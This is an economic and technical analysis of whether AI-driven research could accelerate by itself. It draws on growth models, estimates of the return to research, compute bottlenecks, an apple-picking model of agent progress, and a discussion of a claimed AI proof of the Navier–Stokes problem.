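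Improvements of a fixed size can't keep getting easier forever. If work comes in whole steps, each reduction saves at least one step, and every improvement takes at least one. If the first improvement takes *w*₀ steps, the work can fall at most *w*₀ − 1 times in a row, or nine times for an improvement that first takes 10 steps. After that, the systems have to make larger improvements or receive different information to show further gain. This limit is remote for real AI development. If the first improvement took 10²⁰ steps, a laboratory could halve the work 66 times before reaching the limit.

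Sunehag also shows that a very simple program can meet his criterion. It searches an unordered catalogue for words and sorts the entries into groups as it goes, so later searches can start from a smaller group. Over a limited series of requests, each round makes two more words quick to find and takes less work than the round before. Nobody would expect this program to cause an intelligence explosion, so a few rounds of recursive gain in an AI laboratory would not be enough to predict one either.

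### When a kept result repays its cost

A tool that saves work on every task may still be a waste of effort. Suppose it costs *C* to make, saves *s* on each task and needs upkeep of *k* per task, all in the same units. Over *H* tasks, it is worth having if

*H*(*s* − *k*) > *C*

If a team spends 30 hours on a testing program that saves 2 hours per task but needs half an hour of upkeep each time, the team recovers those 30 hours after 20 tasks. A tool that is useful less and less often can take more time than it saves. For example, one that saves an hour on tasks 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on saves only 10 hours over 1,000 tasks, while three minutes of upkeep per task would take 50 hours.

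Old results can also make later changes harder. Once other programs depend on a component's responses, any replacement has to give the same responses. Sunehag constructs a case in which the responses follow no pattern, so the work of building a compatible replacement grows in proportion to the number of responses. Keeping the old component takes only a small, fixed amount of work. Developers may therefore keep an inferior tool that many other programs rely on.

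### Human work and machine work

Up to this point, "work" has meant a single total, but an AI laboratory uses both people and machines. If they can work at the same time without waiting for each other, the slower of the two sets the length of the project:

time = the larger of (human work / human speed) and (machine work / machine speed)

The table gives both kinds of work in days at a fixed speed.

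| Improvement | Human work | Machine work | Time with full overlap | Time without overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 days | 1 day | 10 days | 11 days |
| Second | 4 days | 3 days | 4 days | 7 days |

If human and machine work fully overlap, the second improvement takes 4 days instead of 10, even though the machines do three times as much work. Whether this counts as recursive gain depends on the measure, because human work fell while machine work rose. Further automation would save less time in this example. Cutting human work again, from 4 days to 1, would only shorten the project to 3 days, because the machines would still need that long to finish.

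A laboratory that trains on outside programmers' code and buys tasks from experts may reduce the work its own staff do without reducing the total amount of human work.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

A recent mathematical result shows how far machine work can replace human work on a single problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and for about 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), released on 8 September, presents a proof that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The breakdown is called a *singularity*, which the mathematics magazine Plus explains as a point where the equations predict that some quantity becomes infinite.

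About 10,000 agents worked on the proof. According to other OpenAI figures quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, they took 88 hours and used 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens. Producing a version for Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step, took another 17 hours. At $50 per million output tokens, the price Artificial Analysis (2026) lists for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's best public model at the time, 130 billion tokens would cost $6.5 million. This is only a rough guide, because it leaves out input tokens and the agents ran on a different model, which OpenAI described as "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

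These figures may leave out some of the work behind the proof. OpenAI says it started the project after hearing rumours that two of the Millennium Prize problems had been solved, and even a rumour is a small hint about where to look. Axios also reports questions about unpublished research by outside mathematicians. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, OpenAI denies all allegations about the proof's origins. If any such research reached the agents, the token count would understate the work needed to get from public mathematics to the proof.

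In the days after the proof's release, TVP World reported that mathematicians had not yet independently accepted it, and that the prize rules require publication in an approved outlet followed by a period of scrutiny. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* already treated the problem as solved. The Lean version makes a faulty step unlikely, so reviewers can concentrate on whether the formal statement matches the official problem.

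That clearly saves people work. Cook (2026) points out in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* that such formal proofs were extremely tedious to produce until very recently.

But days before the announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao had argued that problems like this one matter mainly as a way to develop mathematical understanding. He thought a solution would add almost no value if it came from an autonomous AI system that used enormous computing power and hid its process. Sunehag treats the proof's effect on human understanding as an empirical question, which depends on whether readers get ideas from it that reduce their work on related problems.

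The first follow-up papers give mixed evidence. The day after the release, Zhuoni Chi and Shaozhen Cao posted a paper that builds on the theorem to prove a further result. Their paper shows that the result is reusable, but it is weaker evidence that people have learned the method, because they used a language model to inspect the Lean version. Zhen Lei and Xiao Ren later gave a more accessible account of part of the construction, which is closer to what Tao asked for. Neither paper measures how much work the proof saves. Mathematicians will know more once they have tried the proof's ideas on other equations.

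### What groups of agents cost

Running thousands of agents at once saves time but usually takes more total work. The philosopher Toby Ord studied OpenAI's published results for groups of 1, 4 and 16 agents on a benchmark called SEC-Bench Pro. Sunehag reports that Ord estimated four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as one agent to reach the same score, and sixteen needed about four times as many. If the agents worked fully in parallel, each of the four would process about half as many tokens as the single agent, and each of the sixteen about a quarter, so the group of sixteen would finish in about a quarter of the time.

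Kilo, a company that sells software for running groups of agents, claims the opposite. In its tests with GPT-6 Astra, groups did better on hard problems at lower total cost, because agents stopped duplicating work and quit once one had the answer. Kilo has an interest in this result, but the two claims may also rest on different comparisons. Agents that share their findings can outperform agents that all repeat the same search and still use more tokens than a single agent.

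In a small example from Sunehag, two components each hold one binary digit and must report whether the digits differ. This takes 13 operations if the components have fixed roles and 18 if they don't, compared with 5 for a single process that holds both digits. Agreeing on roles takes 3 extra operations once and saves 5 on every later task, so organisation is itself an inherited result that can save more work than it takes to set up.

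### From conditions to measurements

Sunehag's inequalities give conditions that must hold for the next improvement to get easier, but they contain no measured rates. They would be hard to apply directly to a laboratory's records, because least work is a minimum over everything a system could have done. One successful project only shows that the minimum is no higher than the work that project took. If the next model takes less work, the reason may be waste in the previous project rather than a lower minimum.

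METR (2026) proposes a more practical measurement, the *expenditure horizon*. It compares how much people and AI agents improve a piece of software for the same amount of money, and looks for the budget above which people achieve more. METR tried it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, where each further 1 percent improvement cost very roughly $2,500 in human labour. Researchers could repeat the measurement with successive AI models, keeping the percentage improvement the same, to see whether the cost to agents is falling. A fall would still be weak evidence about frontier development, where running an experiment can cost far more than the labour of designing it.

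## Growth models: AI's help to research against rising difficulty

Economists have long asked a version of Sunehag's question about whole industries, which is whether research gets easier or harder as knowledge builds up, and by how much. Their models use growth rates rather than details of single tools and tasks, and researchers can at least try to estimate these rates from public figures. Once AI systems do some of the research, such a model gives a test for self-sustaining acceleration.

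### Research effort and the stock of ideas

In Paul Romer's 1990 model of economic growth, technology improves at a rate proportional to research effort, so doubling the number of researchers makes it grow twice as fast for good. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of industrialised economies contradicts this, and proposed a modified model. Later work usually writes it as

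growth rate of *A* = θ × *I*^λ / *A*^β

*A* is the level of technology, which stands for all the ideas found so far, *I* is research effort, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ sets how much extra effort speeds up research at a given moment. It is below 1 if people working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) cites a review of earlier estimates that found fairly strong diminishing returns of this kind.

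The exponent β is the net result of two opposite effects. Existing ideas help researchers find new ones, but researchers tend to find the easiest ideas first, which leaves the harder ones. The table shows what happens when the stock of ideas doubles and research effort stays the same.

| β | New ideas per year | Growth rate of technology |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Double | Unchanged |
| 0.5 | Rise by 41 percent | Falls by 29 percent |
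| 1 | Unchanged | Falls by 50 percent |
| 2 | Fall by 50 percent | Falls by 75 percent |

Romer's model is the case in which β is 0. For any β above 0, a constant research staff makes technology grow ever more slowly. To hold the growth rate steady, effort has to grow fast enough for *I*^λ to keep up with *A*^β, which gives

growth rate of *A* = (λ/β) × growth rate of *I*

The ratio λ/β is the *return to research*, or *r*. It also explains Jones's conclusion that long-run growth depends on outside factors such as population growth, which can keep increasing the number of researchers.

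In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) studied various industries, products and firms, and found research getting harder everywhere they looked. In their best-known case, computer chips, doubling a chip's density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

An 18-fold increase in research effort is only a little over four doublings. Over roughly 40 years, at one doubling every two years, chip density doubled about 20 times. Dividing the two gives an *r* of nearly 5, so each doubling of effort still produced almost five doublings of chip density, even though research got much harder. If chips could do the research themselves, that would be more than enough for progress to accelerate.

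The evidence for rising difficulty is also weaker than it looks. Erdil and colleagues note that Guzey and colleagues criticised the findings in 2021 for depending on how one counts research effort, especially for chips. When Erdil and colleagues re-examined Bloom's group's figures for the whole American economy, they found that productivity had grown by 1.41 percent a year and research effort by 5.15 percent, for a ratio of 0.27. But the two had risen so closely together that 66 years of data were equivalent to only about three independent observations for estimating λ and β separately. By the usual statistical standard, the data could not even rule out that research effort had no effect on productivity, though most economists have other reasons to believe that it did.

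### Adding AI to the research staff

Cunningham and colleagues apply Jones's model to AI by letting *A* stand for algorithmic efficiency. They add AI capability, which rises with efficiency and training compute and contributes to research alongside people. A gain in efficiency then affects later discoveries in two ways. It adds to the stock of known methods and leaves fewer easy ones to find, as in Jones's model. It also produces a more capable AI system, which helps to find still better algorithms.

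They measure the strength of each link as an *elasticity*, the percentage change in an output caused by a 1 percent change in one input while the others stay fixed. To get the strength of the loop, they multiply the elasticities along it. Growth accelerates without any increase in outside inputs if

direct effect of efficiency on new discoveries + (effect of efficiency on capability × effect of capability on new discoveries) > 1

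The threshold is 1 because the growth rate is new discoveries per year divided by the existing level. If the level rises by 1 percent, the growth rate rises only if discoveries increase by more than 1 percent.

Suppose the direct effect is 0.2, a 1 percent gain in efficiency raises capability by 2 percent, and a 1 percent gain in capability raises discoveries by 0.3 percent. The loop has a strength of 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 and the total is 0.8, so progress slows without more people or chips. If AI becomes more useful in research and the 0.3 rises to 0.5, the total is 1.2 and progress speeds up. The table shows how long successive doublings of efficiency would take if the total stayed constant and the first doubling took 12 months.

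| Total elasticity | 1st doubling | 2nd | 5th | 10th | Regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 12 months | 13.8 | 20.9 | 41.8 | Slowing |
| 1.0 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 | Steady exponential growth |
| 1.2 | 12 months | 10.4 | 6.9 | 3.4 | Self-sustaining acceleration |

Steady growth without outside help requires a total of exactly 1, which would be a coincidence. AI progress can look steady today because companies keep adding researchers and chips, which makes up for a total below 1. In the bottom row, the doubling times shrink so fast that they add up to less than eight years, after which efficiency would be infinite. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for this mathematical case. No real system could reach infinite efficiency, because some limit would lower the elasticities first.

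Full automation is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for acceleration. If the total were 0.8, a laboratory whose AI systems did all its research could still slow down, because each round of better algorithms would raise its research output by too little to offset the rising difficulty. A laboratory that still employed people could accelerate if the total were 1.2.

The elasticities can also change over time. Suppose training a model requires two processes that each use 50 units of compute, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if AI reduces that process's compute use to zero, the total falls only from 100 to 50, so efficiency at most doubles. Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a *growth spurt*, and expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, such as in making models run faster. New network designs take far more resources to test.

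For similar reasons, they think a narrow set of abilities is more likely to accelerate in the near term than a broad one. The loop only requires AI systems to get better at finding algorithms, so in principle algorithmic efficiency could improve quickly while the same systems made slow progress at most paid work.

### What *r* says about acceleration

Forethought asks how many times output doubles when cumulative research input doubles. On a path of steady exponential growth, this number equals Jones's λ/β, and the test is whether it exceeds 1.

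That test is a special case of Cunningham and colleagues' condition. If one subtracts the direct effect from both sides and divides by what is left on the right, the condition becomes

*r* × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

If AI systems do all the research, and doubling efficiency lets the same chips do twice as much of it, the last two terms multiply to 1 and the condition becomes *r* > 1. Before full automation, people and experiments still account for much of the research effort, so the product of these terms may be well below 1 and *r* has to be correspondingly higher.

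Human population growth is a historical example of a feedback loop with *r* above 1. Forethought notes that the world's population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, and the following doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. More people meant more farmers and more ideas for better farming, which could feed more people. Forethought expects every such acceleration to end, because returns fall as a system approaches its physical limits.

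For software, the most careful estimates of *r* come from Erdil and colleagues:

| Field | Central estimate of *r* | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming (optimisation under linear constraints) | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

Only the logic solvers are clearly above 1. Each row relies on a single figure for how fast efficiency grew and a count of people who published on the subject. That count is a rough measure of effort. It leaves out growth in the compute available for experiments, and in a new field a narrow count can rise much faster than a broad one because it starts from a lower base.

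Erdil and colleagues had far better data for Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose volunteers record how many test runs they make every day. They estimate that *r* is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so it is probably, but not certainly, below 1. Simply dividing Stockfish's yearly efficiency growth of 55 percent by the 23 percent growth in the number of tests gives an *r* of 2.4, almost three times the estimate from the full model. Simple division works only if both quantities grow at steady rates, and Stockfish made a large jump in 2020 when it adopted a neural network. Division also gave a higher number than the full model in the other four fields, though often only slightly.

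Forethought cites two estimates of *r* for AI software, both with ranges that extend above and below 1. A review by Eth and Davidson puts *r* between 0.5 and 2, and Davidson and Houlden estimate 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. The higher figure partly reflects the new capabilities that better software gives AI systems, which efficiency measures miss. Forethought concludes that software progress is about as likely as not to accelerate by itself after full automation, leaving aside regulation and other human obstacles.

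These estimates are not independent of one another. Forethought's figures for individual fields match those of Erdil and colleagues after rounding. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) say that both their paper and Eth and Davidson's draw heavily on one set of estimates from 2024. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) call the evidence for increasing returns suggestive but highly uncertain, because the data are weak and the models probably have the wrong form.

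### Feedback through chips and money

Better software is one way AI could speed up its own development. Forethought also considers AI systems that design better chips, and AI systems and robots that build more chips.

For chip design, Forethought starts with an *r* of about 5, close to the figure implied by Bloom and colleagues' 18-fold increase. This falls to about 3 if thinking accounts for 60 percent of the inputs to chip research and the rest is equipment and materials. It then roughly doubles because better chips can also be used to train more capable models. Forethought lowers the estimate to perhaps 4 to account for falling returns, then somewhat further because experts think current chip technology is nearing its fundamental limits. It still expects *r* to be well above 1. For chip production, it argues that twice as many robots could build twice as many factories and robots, so any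 improvement in robot technology would push *r* above 1.

In Forethought's model, the *r* values of loops that run together add up, so progress is more likely to accelerate as AI takes over more of the supply chain:

| AI has fully automated | Chance that progress accelerates |
|---|---|
| Software research | About 50 percent |
| Software research and chip design | About 75 percent |
| Software research, chip design and chip production | About 90 percent |

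The percentages are judgements rather than calculated results, and Forethought presents the whole analysis as a rough research note.

Cunningham and colleagues include a similar financial loop in their model. More capable AI brings in revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which make AI more capable. In principle this could sustain an acceleration even if nobody found a better algorithm. The loop already operates within individual companies, and AI companies' revenue has typically grown about threefold a year. But investors still pay for most of their spending, so budgets depend on investors' expectations as well as on revenue. Cunningham and colleagues leave loops of this kind out when they put numbers into the model, because these loops take longer to complete.

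### Putting numbers into the condition

They begin with the return to research. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year. On the input side, staff at leading AI companies has grown two- to threefold a year, and the stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold, so they assume that total research effort has also tripled. Since growth rates compound, they divide logarithms:

*r* = ln 3 / ln 3 = 1

The estimate of how much efficiency raises capability comes from the capability index. Across many models, multiplying training compute by *e* (about 2.72) is associated with a gain of about 6.5 points, and doubling it with a gain of about 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues assume that better algorithms raise capability as much as an equal increase in compute would. They use one index point as the unit of capability, a choice that affects the size of the separate terms but not their product.

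The missing term is how much research effort rises with each index point. The condition requires

1 × 6.5 × increase per point > 1

so the increase has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15 percent. By the index, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 is one point better than Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic would therefore meet the condition if switching from one to the other made its whole research operation 15 percent more productive.

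To compare this with experience, Cunningham and colleagues go back to February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet together with its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies at the time had not shown clearly that AI made engineers faster, and one well-known experiment found that it slowed them down. Claude Opus 4.8 is 16 points higher on the index. In a survey for the *system card* (a technical report that accompanies a model) of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff reported a roughly fourfold gain in productivity from using Claude. If productivity rose from 1 to 4 over 16 points, each point brought

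4^(1/16) − 1 ≈ 9 percent

This is well short of 15 percent, so they conclude that AI progress is probably not yet accelerating by itself.

Tripling efficiency in a year adds 6.5 × ln 3, or about 7.1 points. At 9 percent per point, those points would raise research effort about 1.85-fold. But in the past, effort had to triple each year for efficiency to keep tripling. On these figures, if companies stopped adding people and chips, AI's own help would replace more than half of the lost growth in effort, measured in logarithms, and progress would slow.

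### A faster rate of efficiency growth

The figure of 1 for the return to research depends on the threefold growth in efficiency, a 2024 estimate that covers only pretraining. Cunningham and colleagues cite several other estimates. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates pretraining gains at 1.5-fold a year in small runs and 2.5-fold at the frontier. The compute needed to match GPT-2's pretraining loss fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, which is also about 2.5-fold a year. For all methods together, including post-training, Whitfill and colleagues' 2025 estimate was 3.5-fold a year, and the 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* was tenfold.

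Cunningham and colleagues calculate the threshold only for the threefold rate. The other rows below use their formula, with growth in research effort kept at threefold and the effect on capability kept at 6.5.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Return to research | Threshold per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18 percent |
| 3-fold | 1.00 | 15 percent |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13 percent |
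| 10-fold | 2.10 | 7 percent |

With tenfold growth, the threshold falls below the survey's 9 percent, and the same test implies a self-sustaining acceleration. The result changes at about sevenfold growth. The high estimate is relevant because the capability index measures finished models, and post-training contributes a great deal to them. An estimate that omits post-training is probably too low for this purpose.

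However, the tenfold rate is hard to reconcile with the rest of the calibration. At 6.5 points for each factor of *e*, a tenfold yearly gain in efficiency would add 15 points a year even if training compute did not grow. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and mid-2026, including any gain from larger training runs. One pair of models is weak evidence, but it suggests that efficiency grew more slowly than tenfold a year or that each gain added less to capability than assumed. If better algorithms contributed 10 points a year rather than 15, the threshold would be 11 percent, again above the survey figure.

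Research effort may also be growing faster than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have started at 1 percent or less, so it may still have been small at the end. But if running AI models made up 5 percent of research spending over that period, effort would have grown at a yearly rate of about 4.5-fold instead of threefold, and the threshold would be 10 percent even with tenfold growth in efficiency. Such a sudden change also undermines the method, because the return to research equals a ratio of growth rates only while those rates are steady. For Stockfish, the ratio was off by a factor of three, and a smaller error would be enough to change the conclusion here.

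### How much AI helps researchers

The survey's fourfold gain is at least as doubtful. Cunningham and colleagues call it very likely an overestimate. Staff were judging their own productivity, and technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of only 1.4- to 2-fold. A twofold gain over 16 points would be about 4 percent per point, too little to meet even the lowest threshold in the table.

People's work is also only part of research. An engineer who writes code four times as fast may still wait just as long for an experiment to finish. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour's weight in research effort equals its share of the cost, a fourfold gain in labour multiplies total effort by 4^(1/3), or about 1.6, a gain of 3 percent per point.

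The figure also combines data on two different models, so it could be too high or too low. The 16 points are for Claude Opus 4.8, while the fourfold gain comes from a survey about Claude Mythos Preview. If the two models score differently on the index, the fourfold gain corresponds to a different number of points.

However, 9 percent is an average, and acceleration depends on how much the next point adds. Cunningham and colleagues expect this amount to be rising. The step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did almost nothing for AI research, since neither model could help with it, while the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped a good deal. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last 8 of the 16 points, each of those would have added 19 percent, and the condition would hold even at the 15 percent threshold.

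Other evidence also suggests that AI's contribution is growing. When Anthropic compared its models' decisions about AI research with those of its human researchers, Claude models from 2025 made the better decision half the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time in April 2026. Anthropic's engineers also merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though more code does not mean proportionally more research. But in METR's test on the NanoGPT speedrun, agents found cheap improvements quickly and then made almost no further progress once a run had cost a few thousand dollars, while people kept finding improvements as spending rose.

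Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to estimate the missing term without relying on self-reported productivity. A more capable AI system can replace a larger number of weaker ones. They use a 2023 study of how developers can trade training compute against compute used for answering to infer that a one-point gain on the index is worth about as much as 15 to 30 percent more AI workers. They then multiply this by the share of research spending that goes to running AI systems to get the effect on total research effort.

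This lets us work backwards from the threshold. If a point is worth 30 percent more AI workers, a laboratory would need to spend about half its research budget on running AI to reach 15 percent. If a point is worth only 15 percent more, even the whole budget would fall just short. Reaching the 7 percent threshold would take about a quarter of the budget in the first case and half in the second. Cunningham and colleagues think the actual share is still low, which would put AI's contribution below the survey figure of 9 percent. But the 2023 study predates today's agents, and the method assumes that laboratories divide their budgets efficiently between people, experiments and AI.

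Overall, the evidence favours their negative conclusion for the period since early 2025. Reversing it requires either combining the highest estimate of efficiency growth with a survey answer that the people using it distrust, or assuming that most of AI's help arrived very recently. The second possibility is more serious because none of the published figures could rule it out.

### Measurements that would settle it

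AI companies already hold most of the missing numbers. Cunningham and colleagues list what they could publish without giving away how their models work:

| Unknown | What outsiders have now | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of algorithmic efficiency | Estimates from 2.5- to 10-fold a year at the frontier, with poor data on training compute since 2024 | Training and post-training compute of newer models |
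| Growth of research effort | Total staff numbers and estimates of the chip stock | Spending on researchers, experiments and AI use, year by year |
| Share of research spending on running AI | Almost nothing | The share itself, and how it changes |
| AI's effect on research output | Surveys and benchmarks | Trials that give some researchers a better model than others |
| Effect of algorithms on capability | An estimate that treats better algorithms and more compute alike | Efficiency gains measured at several sizes of training run |

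Most of these would require little more than a company's own accounts and training records. The trials would be harder because existing studies mostly compare work with and without AI, while the condition depends on the difference between one model and a slightly better one. A useful trial would randomly assign the two models to comparable research teams and measure how much each team improved a real training process.

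Researchers would also need to know how far more thinking can replace more experiments. The ideal study would randomly vary how much labour and compute teams get, but this would be expensive at the scale of a frontier laboratory. A company could lower the cost by varying AI labour instead of human labour. It would be even cheaper to ask its research managers how much more progress they would make if it doubled only their researchers, only their compute, or both. If they expected little from extra researchers alone, a large supply of AI researchers would also achieve little without more chips.

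## What can slow the feedback: scarce inputs, delays and sharing between laboratories

If AI systems did most of a laboratory's research, the laboratory would have far more labour but no more chips for testing ideas. Whether progress then sped up by itself would depend on how well extra thinking could replace experiments, how long an improvement took to reach the next system, and how much laboratories learned from each other.

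### Complements and substitutes

Two inputs are *substitutes* if more of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and *complements* if it mostly can't. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements. In a common formula, here with equal weights, a laboratory with research compute K and labour L (human or AI) has

research effort = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

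When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of K × L. In the table, compute stays at 1 and only labour increases.

| Research labour | Effort if σ = 0.5 | Effort if σ = 1 | Effort if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 1.998 | 32 | 266 |

If σ is 0.5, research effort never quite doubles, however many AI researchers the laboratory runs. The feedback through AI capability fades, leaving only the direct effect of existing methods on new discoveries. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that progress could then accelerate by itself only if this direct effect were above 1. They find that fairly implausible, because an effect that large would make a constant staff of human researchers enough for an intelligence explosion.

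A careful researcher may learn more from one experiment than a careless one learns from ten, but promising ideas still need expensive tests. Cunningham (2025), in the draft *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds*, argues that how much AI helps depends on how the value of ideas is distributed. If each idea's value is random and unrelated to that of similar ideas, AI doesn't help, because only testing can find the good ones. If there is a pattern, AI could help a great deal by predicting which ideas are worth testing.

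### Two estimates from the same budgets

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the way laboratories spend money. They collected 27 yearly records for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024. When compute gets cheaper relative to wages, a laboratory that wants to keep costs down should buy much more compute per employee if the two are substitutes, and only a little more if they are complements. This gives

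ln(research compute per employee) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

They estimated a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which means that compute can largely be replaced by thinking.

They then replaced compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory can run, because useful experiments may have to grow as frontier models do. This number is the laboratory's research compute divided by the compute for a frontier training run. The estimate fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

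The estimates conflict because the price of compute fell while the price of a frontier-sized experiment rose. If a unit of compute becomes half as expensive but a frontier run needs ten times as many units, each experiment costs five times as much. Wages made up a shrinking share of spending over the period. Measured by the price of compute, laboratories were shifting towards an input that was getting cheaper, which suggests they were substituting compute for labour. If the price of a frontier-sized experiment is used instead, they were spending more on an input that was getting more expensive, which suggests they couldn't do without it.

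Better data might not settle which version is right, since that depends on whether results from small experiments hold at large scale. AI could ease the shortage by getting better at predicting large runs from small ones. The existing data are also weak. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a different estimate, that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. The estimates of σ would not be affected if the assumed ratio were wrong by a constant factor, but they would be if the true ratio changed over time. This matters most for the version based on frontier experiments, because a fixed ratio means that the number of such experiments a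 laboratory can run never changes. These figures therefore can't show whether the need for experiments would stop an acceleration.

### Running the AI researchers

AI systems that do research also need chips to run on, so *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates two kinds of progress: *capability*, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and *efficiency*, how much research it does on those tasks per unit of compute.

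If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress. With Tadepalli's central value of 0.61 for the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ), unlimited AI labour would raise research capacity at most about 6-fold if it covered half of all tasks, and about 370-fold if it covered 90 percent. If only capability improves, the laboratory spreads the same compute over more tasks without gaining researchers. Progress accelerates by itself only if both improve fast enough relative to the growth in research input.

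Tadepalli estimates the return on efficiency at 1.07 and the return on capability at 3.45. Both must exceed 1 for an intelligence explosion in the model. The capability figure comes from METR's time horizons and assumes that the task lengths in METR's tests resemble those in AI research. In 200,000 simulations with different plausible inputs, both returns exceeded 1 in 49 percent of cases, and efficiency was the lower of the two in 80 percent. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49 percent as the probability of an intelligence explosion because the inputs are so uncertain. The model also leaves out shortages of compute for training and for experiments, and either shortage would make acceleration harder.

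Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) applies a similar framework to fields from cancer treatment to software, and adds the strength of bottlenecks as a separate factor. A field in which AI does most tasks very well could still gain little if it cannot easily do without the remaining tasks.

### Algorithms that need scale

Some algorithms help only in large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compared transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network, trained at several sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a stricter one.

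When the results are extrapolated to 2023 training budgets, replacing LSTMs with early transformers cuts the compute needed by a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and data cuts it by another factor of 3.7, and the other changes considered cut it by a combined factor of 2.6. The total reduction is about 3,360-fold, and the first two changes account for 88 percent of it on a logarithmic scale. Earlier research estimated a 22,000-fold reduction, so part of the gain remains unexplained.

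If this pattern continues, a halt in compute growth would also slow algorithmic progress. A laboratory would have trouble even finding the best new algorithms, because they might look unimpressive in small tests. An extreme formula from Cunningham and colleagues shows the effect:

capability = (the smaller of algorithm quality and training compute) × training compute

With 10 units of training compute, raising algorithm quality from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising quality further, from 10 to 1,000, adds nothing until the laboratory has more compute.

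Scale dependence also makes the speed of algorithmic progress harder to define. For one series of ever larger models, the researchers calculate that efficiency grows by 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs but not at all relative to ordinary transformers. The growth models require a single rate, so their results can depend on the baseline used to calculate it.

This limit has direct experimental support, but the largest models in the experiments had only 29 million weights, so the figures for 2023 require a very long extrapolation. The figures also leave out reinforcement learning and everything developed since. Cunningham and colleagues suggest another possible explanation, that laboratories found algorithms suited to large runs because they were planning larger runs. With fixed compute, laboratories would have more reason to look for algorithms that work well at their current scale.

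### When agents run out of easy improvements

AI agents may also use up the improvements they can find. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an agent optimising an algorithm to a robot helping to pick apples. The robot quickly clears the low branches, and a second robot of the same height finds little left to pick.

The post *An apple picking model for AI R&D* estimates that agents in March 2026 could make about as much progress on an optimisation problem as a month of professional work would, but then needed a stronger model or better surrounding software to get further. The post calls this a very loose reading of the evidence, and newer models may do better.

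Each generation of models then brings a one-time jump. Suppose a laboratory gets a new model every four months, and each adds a month's worth of human progress. The laboratory makes five months' worth of progress every four months, which is 25 percent faster than people alone but still a steady pace. Progress accelerates only if the jumps get bigger or the models arrive more often.

The agents' progress soon stalled in METR's NanoGPT speedrun test, which fits this model. But the test is a single small contest, and Cunningham and Shetty also worked on it, so it isn't independent support.

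### Acceleration in only some tasks

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish *narrow* capability, which helps to find better algorithms, from *broad* capability, which is useful in the wider economy. They think narrow capability could accelerate without broad capability. This acceleration could also reach coding and much of mathematics, where a program can easily check the work.

A lack of data could produce such a split. Larger and more efficient models might surpass people at optimising algorithms but still lack the examples they need for practical jobs. The split might not last, however. Cunningham and colleagues note that a narrow system could discover how to learn new tasks from very few examples, which would also raise broad capability. Nobody has yet measured the two feedback effects separately.

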